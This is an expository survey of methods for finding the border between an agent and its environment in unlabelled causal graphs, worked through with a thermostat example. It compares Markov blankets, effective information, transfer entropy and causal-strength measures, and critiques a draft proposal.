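# Partitioning causal graphs into agent and environment with information-theoretic cuts

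## Causal graphs, information and what it means to cut them

Agent–environment partitioning divides a set of interacting variables into those that make up an agent (a system that takes in information and acts on its surroundings) and those that make up its environment. In most models of decision-making, the modeller names the agent at the outset and then studies what it does. One family of methods instead starts from a network of influences with no agent marked on it and places the border where the least information crosses. These methods draw on causal inference, information theory and graph theory.

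A thermostat and its surroundings can be described with five variables: weather, sensor, memory, actuator and room. The outdoor sensor registers whether the weather is cold, a memory cell stores the reading, the actuator switches the heating on or off accordingly, and the room warms up or stays cool. The engineer who installed the thermostat knows that the sensor, memory and actuator are the device, and that the weather and room are its environment. Suppose a procedure has only five unlabelled columns of zeros and ones, and can set any column and observe the other four. It would have to identify the device's three columns from how the columns influence one another, because the values alone don't show which variables belong to the device.

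Biologists want such a procedure because obvious borders don't always mark out individuals. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, look for a way to identify individuals without relying on features such as cell membranes, which may be only one way of holding together. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, yet the colony persists and adapts as a whole. A virus genome encodes only a small fraction of the proteins needed for its replication, and the host cell supplies the rest. Ideally, their method would let a visitor to another planet identify the individuals there from a quantitative survey, with hardly any prior idea of what life looked like. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the idea to populations of species. In that study, a group of species counts as an individual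 if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts can and if adding another species makes the prediction worse.

AI researchers want to identify agents mostly for safety reasons. A system that pursues a goal competently may do harm in conditions its designers never anticipated, so *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers need tools for finding such systems. The parts of a program are a poor guide to where the agent is. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns from reward, may consist of an actor that chooses moves and a learner that updates the actor, and only the whole system behaves in a goal-directed way. Kenton and colleagues also point to a gap in an earlier proposal by Flint, who described an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. This description doesn't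 specify which part of the system is the agent and which part is its environment.

The same difficulty arises at the level of the group when language models work together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether such groups are mere collections or integrated collectives. Without special instructions, the groups showed strong synergy over time but little coordinated alignment across agents. When each agent had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary and directed at the shared goal. Riedl's test uses recorded behaviour and does not cut a causal graph, but if the result holds up, a few lines of prompt can shift the natural border around a fixed set of programs.

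### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where each arrow marks a direct influence that an intervention would reveal. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. In the thermostat, for example, an arrow runs from the sensor to the memory because forcing the sensor to a different reading changes what the memory stores. No arrow runs back because rewriting the memory doesn't change the sensor's reading.

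In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) draw an arrow from X to Y when X affects Y directly, meaning that intervening on X changes the distribution of Y even while further interventions hold every other variable constant. The weather affects the memory only through the sensor, so the effect disappears when the sensor is held fixed, and the graph has no arrow from weather to memory. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes the same test as the way to discover an arrow by experiment.

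Working out what causes what usually requires intervening in a system as well as observing it. *When Two Become One*, a paper on causal analysis of brain dynamics, describes two neurons, the second of which tends to rise in voltage just after the first fires. The first may be driving the second, or both may be receiving the same input from elsewhere. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by forcing the first neuron to fire and observing the second.

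Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, writes an intervention as do(X = x). Intervening on a variable differs from ordinary conditioning on it. Suppose the weather is cold half the time and the sensor is wrong one time in five. If the sensor reads "cold", the weather is cold with probability 0.8. If somebody forces the sensor to read "cold", the probability stays at 0.5. Kenton and colleagues give each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise, and they define an intervention as replacing that equation with a constant while leaving the other equations alone.

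Janzing and colleagues make two assumptions that most of the methods share. The first is that no hidden variable influences more than one of the variables in the graph. If the sensor and the actuator ran off the same faulty power supply, they would sometimes fail together, and the graph would contain nothing to account for it. The second is the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that does not lie downstream of it. The joint distribution of the whole system then breaks up into a product with one factor per variable. Writing each variable by its initial, the thermostat has

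P(w, s, m, a, r) = P(w) P(s|w) P(m|s) P(a|m) P(r|a).

### Entropy and mutual information

A causal graph records which influences exist but not how strong they are. To put numbers on them, the methods use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

with the sum running over the values X can take. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest reading it as the average number of yes/no questions one would need to determine the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit; a coin that always lands heads has none.

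Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty in another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains in Y once X is known. Timme and Lapish illustrate the ingredients with two linked coins. Each is fair on its own, but they land the same way 80% of the time. Before seeing either coin, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second. After seeing the first, the odds on the second are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.722 bits (Timme and Lapish print 0.73), so the coins share 0.278 bits.

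Mutual information has no direction, since I(X;Y) always equals I(Y;X). It also has no sign, so two coins that always disagree share as much information as two that always agree. Similarly, a sensor that consistently swaps "cold" and "mild" would score as highly as a perfect one. Mutual information can give an arrow a weight, but the arrow's direction has to come from interventions or some further assumption.

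Conditional mutual information is the same quantity when a third variable is already known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

When the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) equals zero, X and Y are independent given Z. For example, someone who already knows the sensor reading learns nothing more about the memory by observing the weather.

Knowing a third variable can also create a dependence. Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs behaves this way. If two independent fair coins set the switches, the mutual information between one switch's position and the light is 0 bits. It rises to 1 bit once the position of the other switch is known. A procedure that compared variables only in pairs would miss the effect of both switches on the light.

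### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside independent of the outside. For a single variable in a causal graph, *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) gives the standard rule, which goes back to Pearl. The blanket consists of the variable's parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and the other parents of those children. The blanket of the thermostat's memory is the sensor and the actuator. The blanket of a landing-light switch has to include the other switch as well as the light, because anyone who knows that the light is on can work out the position of one switch from the position of the other.

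Sets of variables also have blankets, though definitions vary. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (2019) defines the blanket of a set as the smallest collection of outside variables that contains all the information the outside variables carry about the set. For the device (sensor, memory and actuator), this blanket is the weather and the room, which form its outer boundary. The blanket of the outside is the sensor and the actuator, which form the device's inner boundary.

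Writers on the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that treats living and other persistent systems as if they formed beliefs about their surroundings, usually place the Markov blanket between an object's internal variables and the world. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) justifies this by noting that the blanket's statistics fully describe the object's inputs and outputs, much as engineers define a system's boundary by what goes in and out. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* divides the blanket into sensory and active variables, but notes that these are only names for statistical constructs.

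Under that usage, which is more convenient for finding agents, the thermostat's memory is its interior, the sensor and actuator are its boundary, and the weather and room are its environment. The agent is the interior and boundary together.

### Edge cuts and separators

A graph can be split in two by removing a set of links, called an edge cut, or a set of variables, called a separator. Much of the trouble in this area comes from treating the two as the same.

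A bow-tie graph consists of two triangles that share one node. It has six edges and five nodes, with two nodes on the left, two on the right and the shared node in the middle. Separating the left pair from the right pair by removing edges takes at least two edges, either the two that join the middle node to the left pair or the two that join it to the right pair. An edge cut puts every node on one side or the other, and these two smallest cuts put the middle node on different sides. The pairs can also be separated by removing only the middle node, which then doesn't have to be assigned to either side.

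In the thermostat, the edge cut that isolates the device consists of two arrows, weather to sensor and actuator to room, and it leaves three variables on one side and two on the other. The separator consists of two variables, sensor and actuator, and it leaves the memory on one side and the weather and the room on the other. A Markov blanket is a kind of separator. The agent's variables that touch the smallest edge cut do not always form a blanket with an interior to shield. They do in the thermostat, where those variables are the sensor and the actuator. In the bow tie, if the cut leaves the knot on the right and the left pair is the agent, both of the agent's dots touch the cut, so the agent has no interior.

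Deleting a variable from a causal graph is different from learning its value. Deleting the landing light disconnects the two switches, even though learning whether the light is on makes them dependent. The usual fix is to add a link between any two parents of a common child before looking for separators.

Removing an arrow also changes a mechanism, whereas observing the variables in a separator leaves every mechanism as it was. Janzing and colleagues compare an arrow to a wire between two devices. Cutting the wire leaves an open end at the receiving device that needs some input, so they feed it random values with the same overall frequencies as the original source but independent of everything else. If the thermostat's first wire is cut in this way, the sensor receives a fresh coin flip instead of the weather. Sensor and weather then agree half the time instead of 80% of the time, while the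 memory still copies the sensor as accurately as before.

### The thermostat chain

With numbers on its arrows, the thermostat becomes a test case for every method of drawing the border. Write W for the weather, S for the sensor, M for the memory, A for the actuator and R for the room, so that the graph is

W → S → M → A → R.

Every variable is 0 or 1, where 1 means cold weather for W, a "cold" reading for S, a stored "cold" for M, heating on for A and a warm room for R. W is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each later variable copies the one before it, but an error sometimes flips the copy. The errors are independent of one another, with probability 0.2 on the arrows that connect the device to the world (W → S and A → R) and 0.01 on the arrows inside the device (S → M and M → A).

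Since W is fair and each error is equally likely to flip a 0 or a 1, all five variables are fair coins when taken singly, with an entropy of 1 bit. Once the source of an arrow is known, the only remaining uncertainty about its target is whether an error occurred. For an error probability e, that uncertainty is the binary entropy

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e),

and the mutual information across the arrow is 1 − h(e).

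| Arrow | Error | Binary entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| W → S | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.278 bits |
| S → M | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 bits |
| M → A | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.919 bits |
| A → R | 0.2 | 0.722 | 0.278 bits |

The first and last arrows repeat the linked coins example of Timme and Lapish. We can safely use mutual information as the weight of an arrow in this chain because every variable has at most one parent. Under that condition, the postulates of Janzing and colleagues require an arrow's strength to equal the mutual information across it. The landing light example shows that this equality does not hold in general.

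Shared information decreases along the chain. Weather and memory share 0.266 bits, which drops to zero once the sensor reading is known, and weather and room share only 0.088 bits. The intended agent consists of S, M and A. Each of its two internal arrows carries more than three times as much information as either arrow connecting it to the world. Cut-based methods search for this pattern, although the minimum cut need not be the intended one.

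To keep the arithmetic short, the chain leaves out two causal links. Most real thermostats measure the temperature of the room they heat, which would close a loop, and cold weather cools a room whether or not the heating is on, which would add an arrow from W to R.

The chain is also symmetric, because its errors are the same read from either end. Exchanging W with R and S with A therefore leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and no analysis of an unlabelled log without times or interventions could tell the sensor from the actuator. An experimenter could tell them apart by intervening, since forcing S affects M, A and R, while forcing A affects only R.

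Finding the border between agent and environment in an unlabelled system starts with choosing the variables and deciding how to score cuts to the links between them. The next steps are to search for the best division and to sort the boundary variables into those that sense and those that act. Often these steps have to rely on recorded data because nobody can intervene. The last step is to decide whether the enclosed part is an agent at all, which for Kenton and colleagues depends on whether it would adapt if its actions had different effects.

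## Choosing the variables, the time steps and the distribution

Before a method can compute a cut, someone has to decide which variables go into the graph, how to represent time and which probability distribution to use for measuring information. A poor choice can join two unrelated devices or make every border look equally good.

### Variables and hidden common causes

Suppose an electricity company broadcasts a signal that switches storage heaters on when power is cheap, and two heaters in different houses receive it. Each hour the signal is equally likely to be on or off, and each heater independently fails to follow it 1% of the time. Neither heater influences the other, but they are in the same state 98.02% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²), so they share 1 − h(0.0198) = 0.860 bits of mutual information. The thermostat and the weather, which are connected by an arrow, share only 0.278 bits.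 If the graph leaves out the signal and weights its links by mutual information, a cut-based method will tend to keep the two heaters together.

Once the graph includes the signal, it has an arrow from the signal to each heater and none between the heaters, because they are independent given the signal. Switching one heater on by hand would also reveal the mistake, as in the two-neuron example.

Janzing and colleagues assume that no shared cause is missing from the graph. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on finding causal graphs in time series, calls this assumption causal sufficiency. Seven of the nine methods it compares make this assumption. Some of the others mark a suspected hidden cause with a double-headed arrow, which doesn't identify the cause, and they need much more computation. It isn't obvious what weight a double-headed arrow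 should have in a cut, since no mechanism runs from one end to the other.

A causal graph can't include every variable, and it doesn't need to. It can omit a cause that affects only one of its variables, because the model treats that cause as noise.

### Unrolling time or folding it

An agent acts on the world and then senses the result, so the influences between them form a loop. If the thermostat example leaves out the weather and the sensor reads the room temperature instead, with the same error rate of one in five, the arrows form a ring, S → M → A → R → S, and the usual product formula no longer gives a valid probability distribution. Summed over the sixteen possible combinations of values, the product P(s|r) P(m|s) P(a|m) P(r|a) comes to 0.65 instead of 1.

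The standard way to remove a cycle is to unroll the graph, giving each variable a separate node for each time step. The room at 9:00 then influences the sensor at 9:01, and because no arrow points back in time, the cycle is gone. *CITS* (2025), a paper on causal models of neural recordings, also folds the unrolled graph up again, drawing an arrow from one variable to another whenever some copy of the first influences a copy of the second at the same or a later step. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2023) explains that a node can stand for one variable at one moment or for an entire process.

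Whether the graph is folded or unrolled affects what a cut can separate. In the folded graph, each variable belongs to one side for the whole period. The minimum cut of the thermostat's ring removes A → R and R → S, which total 0.556 bits per time step, and separates the device from the room. In the unrolled graph, the ring becomes one long chain. Cutting a single arrow from the room to the next sensor reading, which carries 0.278 bits, separates everything before that moment from everything after it. Separating the device from the room for ten steps requires cutting nineteen arrows, which total 5.28 bits. An unrestricted search would therefore separate earlier time steps from later ones, leaving the agent and its environment mixed on both sides.

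Requiring all copies of a variable to be on the same side prevents this, but it also rules out agents that move or replace their parts, because their variables have to change sides over time.

Folding has a drawback too, since it discards the timing. *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) warns that folded graphs don't always allow correct predictions about interventions. In the folded thermostat, for example, forcing the sensor to read "cold" could mean forcing it for a minute or for a whole day, and the room would respond differently to each. Measuring information on the unrolled graph, and only then adding up the results for each pair of variables, is safer. If the mechanisms stay the same over time, with no firmware update at noon, for example, then a short stretch of the unrolled graph, which Butler and colleagues call a window graph, is enough.

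The lengths of the window and the time step also matter. If the heating takes twenty minutes to warm the room and the window covers only five, the graph will lack the arrow from actuator to room, and a cut there will appear to lose no information. If the readings are an hour apart, a whole cycle of measuring and heating may fall between two of them. The data then no longer show the delay between cause and effect, and as Butler and colleagues point out, algorithms may get the direction of an arrow wrong.

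### The distribution over histories

The mutual information across an arrow depends on how often each state occurs as well as on the mechanism. Suppose each variable in the original thermostat chain perfectly copies the one before it. If the weather is cold half the time, each arrow carries 1 bit. If it is cold 90% of the time, each arrow carries 0.469 bits, and at 99%, 0.081 bits.

If the weather is certain to be cold, every variable in the chain has only one possible value and therefore zero entropy. Since two variables can't share more information than either contains, every arrow carries 0 bits, and no cut loses any information. The same is true of any deterministic system with a known starting state, however complicated, because the start fixes its history. By this measure, a laptop running a known program from known memory contents, with no outside input, would have no internal connections.

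The mechanisms are still there, and forcing the sensor to read "mild" would still switch off the heating. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) makes the same point about a ring of COPY gates, logic elements that repeat their input. The mutual information between successive states of the ring depends only on how varied its starting state is, even though each gate remains necessary and sufficient for what the next one does.

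Adding some randomness to the starting state isn't enough to fix the problem. Lenia is a simulated world, similar to Conway's Game of Life but continuous, in which some patterns keep their shape as they glide along. A contributor to an online forum considered finding such a glider by its low infiltration, which is roughly how much the outside adds to predictions of the inside. The contributor suspected that many unwanted borders would also have low infiltration if the distribution covered only histories in which a lone glider sets off from a random place in a random direction. For example, a border could run through the middle of the glider. The half inside the border is enough to show where the glider is and where it's heading, which determines everything else in that world. Knowing the other half therefore doesn't improve predictions of the inside, so infiltration is low.

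The contributor proposed deriving the distribution from the stable mechanisms of the world. If this Lenia world contains a gun that fires bullets in random directions, the distribution must include histories in which a bullet hits the glider. Half a glider is then a poor candidate, because its future depends on whether a bullet has just hit the other half. Histories in which everything dissolves into noise would be very unlikely, since no mechanism in the world produces them. The contributor also favoured interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, because someone who knows the mechanisms can choose which situations to test instead of relying on a distribution to contain them.

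This seems to me to be the best available answer, but it still leaves something to choose.

 

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a fully specified environment as a set of causal mechanisms and a probability distribution over outside conditions. The gun's mechanism determines where a bullet goes once the gun has fired at some angle. The number of guns and how often they fire are outside conditions, and the best border between the agent and the environment could depend on them.

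### The scale of description

An experimenter can avoid depending on whichever states happen to occur by forcing the system into every state equally often. Effective information is the mutual information, measured under this forcing, between the state of a system and its next state. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses it to compare detailed and coarse descriptions of the same system. Let Pᵢ be the probabilities of the possible next states after the experimenter has forced the system into state i, and let P̄ be the average of these distributions over all n states. Then

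EI = H(P̄) − (1/n) Σ H(Pᵢ).

The first term is large when the outcomes, taken together, are spread over many states, and the second is small when each state has a predictable outcome.

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*, give an example with four states. The first three mix uniformly among themselves, and the fourth stays put:

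| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column averages 1/4, so P̄ is uniform and has an entropy of 2 bits. The first three rows each have an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits and the last has none, so the average is 1.189 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

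If we merge the first three states into one, the merged state always leads to itself, and so does the fourth. P̄ then has an entropy of 1 bit and neither row has any uncertainty, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase causal emergence. In his version with eight states, seven of which mix, the detailed description has 0.54 bits of effective information (0.55 in his paper), while the merged one still has 1 bit.

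Merging the wrong states loses information. Merging the third and fourth states of the example instead leaves only 0.07 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) describes a network of logic gates whose effective information rises from 1.15 to 1.55 bits under one grouping and falls to 0.18 bits under another.

The gain in the four-state example comes entirely from a change of distribution. The experimenter forces the fourth state a quarter of the time in the detailed description, but half the time after the merger. If the state were still forced a quarter of the time, the merged system would have h(0.25) = 0.811 bits, the same as before. Merging states cannot increase mutual information while the underlying distribution stays the same. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this as a criticism.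 It finds no overall gain in effective information under the observed distribution, although other measures of causation do show one.

Hoel defends equal weights at each scale in his 2025 paper. He argues that without them, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. *Causal Geometry* (2020) ties the best causal model to the interventions that an experimenter can perform or model, which would make the best scale depend partly on the experimenter.

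A high score doesn't guarantee a sound description either. Hoel defines forcing a merged state as the average of forcing each of its members. In one of his examples, the best merger combines seven states with different transition probabilities, so the actual effect of forcing the merged state depends on which member the experimenter picks. Zhang and colleagues add that the best merger may not be unique, and that merging states and then running the system forward can give a different result from running it forward and then merging.

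A more basic difficulty with using effective information to find agents is that it compares ways of merging the states of the whole system, whereas a border divides its variables. Suppose the four states in the example are the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 of one bit in the agent and one bit in the environment. Merging the first three leaves a single variable, which records whether both bits are 1. That variable depends on both the agent and the environment, so the merged system can't be divided between them.

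### Looking for agents at the best scale

*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft dated 27 February, nevertheless proposes to find agents with effective information. Its procedure calculates the effective information of candidate mergers and keeps the merger with the highest value. At the resulting scale, it fits a graph of subsystems that exchange messages, aiming for a simple one whose implied transition probabilities are close to the real ones. The draft counts groups of subsystems with strong links inside and weak links to the rest as agents, and treats their borders as Markov blankets.

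The formula for effective information and the finding that mergers can raise it come from earlier work. The draft's central claim is that, in systems shaped by selection, Markov blankets form at the scale with the most effective information. It offers no proof, data or test of this. It proposes a functor (a mapping that preserves structure) from transition matrices to graphs and draws it in a diagram, but doesn't construct it. It also doesn't test the claim that the graph is easiest to recover at the chosen scale. A figure shows effective information rising from 0.8 to 1.4 to 2.1 bits across three scales, but the draft describes no system that has these values.

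The draft's only fully specified example is a four-state transition matrix, but the draft doesn't calculate its effective information. The formula gives 1.23 bits for the four separate states and at most 1 bit for any merger, so the procedure would not merge any of them.

The argument from selection also has gaps. The draft defines the causal power of a subsystem A as I(Future; A)/H(Future), the fraction of the uncertainty about the future that knowing A removes, and claims that selection favours subsystems with more of it. But knowing a barometer's reading can remove much of the uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, even though the barometer doesn't affect the weather. In a deterministic system with a known initial state, the mutual information and the entropy are both zero, so the ratio is undefined.

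The last step of the procedure also treats a low-weight edge cut as if it were a Markov blanket, but the draft doesn't show that groups with weak links between them would have blankets.

Hoel had stopped looking for a single best scale by the time the draft appeared. His 2025 theory, which the draft lists in its references, allows several scales to contribute to a system's causal workings, and *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the analysis to the full hierarchy of scales. An ant colony and the ants in it may both be agents, and a procedure that keeps only the highest-scoring scale could miss either the colony or the ants.

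## Measuring what a cut costs

Comparing cuts through a causal graph requires assigning each one a number of bits. Depending on the measure, this number represents the information the two sides share, how well one side's past predicts the other's future, or the effect of severing the arrows between them. For the border around the thermostat, the largest value is more than three times the smallest. In other systems, one measure gives zero where another gives one bit.

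### Adding up pairs

The simplest method takes every pair of variables that straddles the border and adds up their mutual information:

Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Xᵢ;Yⱼ),

with i running over the variables on one side and j over those on the other. Pairwise statistics are easy to estimate, even from a short record, and they turn the system into an ordinary weighted graph. The sum is right only if all dependence comes in pairs and no two pairs carry the same information.

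The landing light violates the first condition. The pairwise measure gives 0 bits for a border between the two switches and the light, although the switches together determine the light completely and so provide 1 bit of information about it. Experiments that test one switch at a time also miss this dependence. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) weights each arrow by its effective information, which is calculated by forcing the source into every state equally often. If someone flips the other switch at random, the light is on half the time whichever way the first switch points, so the weight is still 0.

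Synergy is dependence that exists among three or more variables together but not in any smaller group of them. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Dark Matter* that synergy is common and tends to dominate systems as the number of components grows. If that holds for the systems in which people look for agents, pairwise measures will miss more of the dependence across a cut as the system gets larger.

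Copies violate the second condition. Suppose three storage heaters follow the electricity company's on/off signal without error. The signal shares 1 bit with each heater, so the sum across the border between them is 3 bits, although the signal contains only 1. With thirty heaters, it would be 30. A border next to a much-copied variable therefore has a large sum even when little information crosses it.

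### Joint mutual information

Treating each side as a single large variable avoids both errors. If X stands for all the variables on one side and Y for all those on the other, the price is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

This measure gives 1 bit for the landing light and 1 bit for the three heaters. It is zero exactly when the two sides are statistically independent. The drawback is that it requires the joint distribution of the whole system, and thirty on/off variables have more than a billion possible combinations.

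Even when estimated perfectly, joint mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which side of the cut influences the other. It also counts dependence created by hidden common causes, such as an unrecorded signal that synchronizes two storage heaters.

Mutual information can also miss a mechanism that is in constant use. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a network that we can build from the landing light. Suppose a timer sets both switches to the same random position. The light comes on only when the switches are in different positions, so it stays off. Because the light never changes, the joint mutual information between it and the rest of the system is 0. But if somebody holds one switch still, the light starts to follow the timer, and 1 bit flows from the timer to the light.

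### Transfer entropy and directed information

Recordings made over time offer a way to get direction without experiments. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined the transfer entropy from one process to another as

T(X→Y) = I(Yₜ ; past of X | past of Y).

Transfer entropy from X to Y is the number of bits by which X's past improves a prediction of Y's present when Y's past is already known. It usually differs from the transfer entropy from Y to X. Schreiber tried it on the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Mutual information with a half-second delay was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of scales. This fitted the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber added that both signals could instead be responding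 to a common external trigger.

Directed information adds up terms of the same kind over a whole recording. Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, write it as

I(X→Y) = Σₜ I(Yₜ ; X₁…Xₜ₋₁ | Y₁…Yₜ₋₁).

Schamberg and Coleman trace the idea to the economist Clive Granger, who counted one series as a cause of another if adding it improved predictions already based on all the other information in the universe. They regard his criterion as a measure of predictive usefulness, because no recording contains that much information and the definition doesn't involve interventions.

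James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, show that synergy is a problem here too. In their second example, each value of a series Z is the exclusive-or of the previous values of two random series, X and Y. The transfer entropy to Z is 0 from X and 0 from Y. Conditioning each on the other source raises both to 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, although each value of Z contains only 1. They explain that conditioning removes the information two sources have in common but adds the information they provide only jointly. Directed information has the same problem because it is a sum of transfer entropies.

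Ay and Polani describe a failure of transfer entropy that matters more for finding agents. Two on/off devices start in opposite states, and at every step each copies the other's last state, so both alternate between on and off. Each device's own past predicts it perfectly, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even though each device's state is determined entirely by the other. In a second pair with the same starting states, each device inverts its own last state and is unaffected by the other. The recordings of the two pairs are identical. A measure of the influence lost by cutting between the devices should be positive for the first pair and zero for the second, but no formula applied to the recordings alone can tell the pairs apart.

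Janzing and colleagues concede that this comparison is somewhat unfair, so they add copying errors, which make the two cases distinguishable. If each copy fails one time in a hundred, their formula gives a transfer entropy of 0.060 bits in each direction, while the mutual information across each arrow is 0.919 bits. If each copy fails one time in five, the transfer entropy is 0.182 bits and the mutual information 0.278. Transfer entropy is therefore about three times as high for the unreliable connection as for the reliable one. Choosing the border with the lowest transfer entropy could mean cutting through the middle of a device whose parts constantly update one another, rather than along its looser connections to the world.

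Conditioning on the right additional variables can bring these measures closer to causation. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) reports that transfer entropy can approximate an interventional measure if the analyst conditions on the best set of other sources. *Directed Information* (2026) gives a condition, due to Raginsky, that is sufficient for calculating the effect of an intervention from observations alone. It requires that the additional variables not be downstream of the supposed cause and that, after conditioning on them, there be no directed information from the supposed effect back to the cause. An agent and an environment that keep responding to each other will often violate the second requirement.

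### Causal strength

Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of the arrows themselves by how much the system changes when noise replaces the signal on each cut arrow. Let K be the set of arrows to cut. The calculation has three steps.

1. For every variable that loses an incoming arrow, average its mechanism over the lost inputs, drawing each one independently:

   P_K(xⱼ | kept causes) = Σ P(xⱼ | kept causes, cut causes) × Π P(cut cause),

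   where the sum runs over the values of the cut causes and the product over the cut causes themselves.

2. Multiply these new factors by the unchanged factors of all the other variables. The result is the post-cutting distribution, P_K.

3. Calculate the relative entropy between the original distribution and the new one:

   C(K) = D(P‖P_K) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / P_K(x)].

Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the system's states with a code designed for P_K when the states follow P.

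Cutting the thermostat's arrow from weather to sensor changes the probabilities of the four combinations of weather and sensor from 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.25 each. The relative entropy is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25) = 0.278 bits. The other variables don't affect the result because their mechanisms stay the same.

The measure satisfies five postulates, which Janzing and colleagues set out before defining it:

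- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them still satisfies the causal Markov condition.
- If the whole graph is X → Y, the arrow's strength is I(X;Y).
- An arrow's strength depends only on how its target responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
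- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

The fourth postulate sets only a minimum because conditional mutual information can be far lower than causal strength. In the timer example, the position of one switch can be inferred from the position of the other. The second switch therefore adds nothing to a prediction of the light, and its conditional mutual information with the light is 0. But its causal strength is 1 bit, because with noise on that wire the light would come on half the time. The two measures agree when a target's direct causes are independent.

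Conditional mutual information measures the effect of ignoring an arrow, whereas causal strength measures the effect of cutting it. Janzing and colleagues illustrate cutting with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is like handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes.

This approach requires a correct causal graph that omits no common causes. The analyst must also know how each mechanism responds to combinations of inputs that never occur. In the timer example, the two switches are never in different states, so observation alone, however long, can't show what the light would do if they were.

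### Why the strengths of arrows don't add up

The joint strength of the arrows in a cut is the sum of their individual strengths if each arrow has a different target. If several arrows lead to the same target, the sum can be too high or too low.

Redundancy makes the sum of the individual arrow strengths too small. Suppose a controller receives three identical copies of a fair on/off reading and acts on the majority. Cutting any one wire and replacing its signal with noise changes nothing, because the other two copies still form a majority, so each arrow has a strength of 0. The combined strength is 0.415 bits for two wires and 1 bit for all three. A method that measured the wires separately and added the results would get a total of 0 and put a border between the readings and the controller, even though the redundancy was there to make that connection reliable.

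In the timer example, adding the strengths of the wires gives too large a total. Each wire from a switch to the light has a strength of 1 bit, but the strength of both when cut together is also 1 bit, because noise on one wire already makes the light completely random.

Cutting more arrows can even cost less. If the timer keeps both switches up 90% of the time, noise on one wire costs 0.469 bits and independent noise on both costs 0.286. With both wires cut, the two random inputs are usually both "up", so the light stays off more reliably than the damage would suggest. (Janzing and colleagues name a different pair of arrows in their version, but their formula fits the two arrows into the gate.)

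Causal strength also counts copies more than once. When three heaters follow the same fair one-bit signal, it gives 3 bits, the same as the pairwise sum. Janzing and colleagues accept this result, and it makes sense as a measure of damage, since the cut disables three separate mechanisms. But it is three times the amount of information that crosses the border.

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) splits the effects of interventions into the parts that a single cause contributes, the parts that several causes duplicate, and the parts that appear only when causes act together. The number of parts grows so fast with the number of variables that the analysis is limited in theory to about five, although the paper considers this less serious in practice. There is also no agreed definition of redundancy.

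### Intervening on variables instead of arrows

Ay and Polani leave the arrows in place and force the variables at one end. Their information flow from X to Y is

I(X→Y) = Σ p(x) p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ],

where the outer sum runs over x and y and the inner one over x′. Without the interventions, this would be the ordinary mutual information. They compare the method to pouring dye into a river to see where the water goes, with the warning that flows of water add up and flows of information don't.

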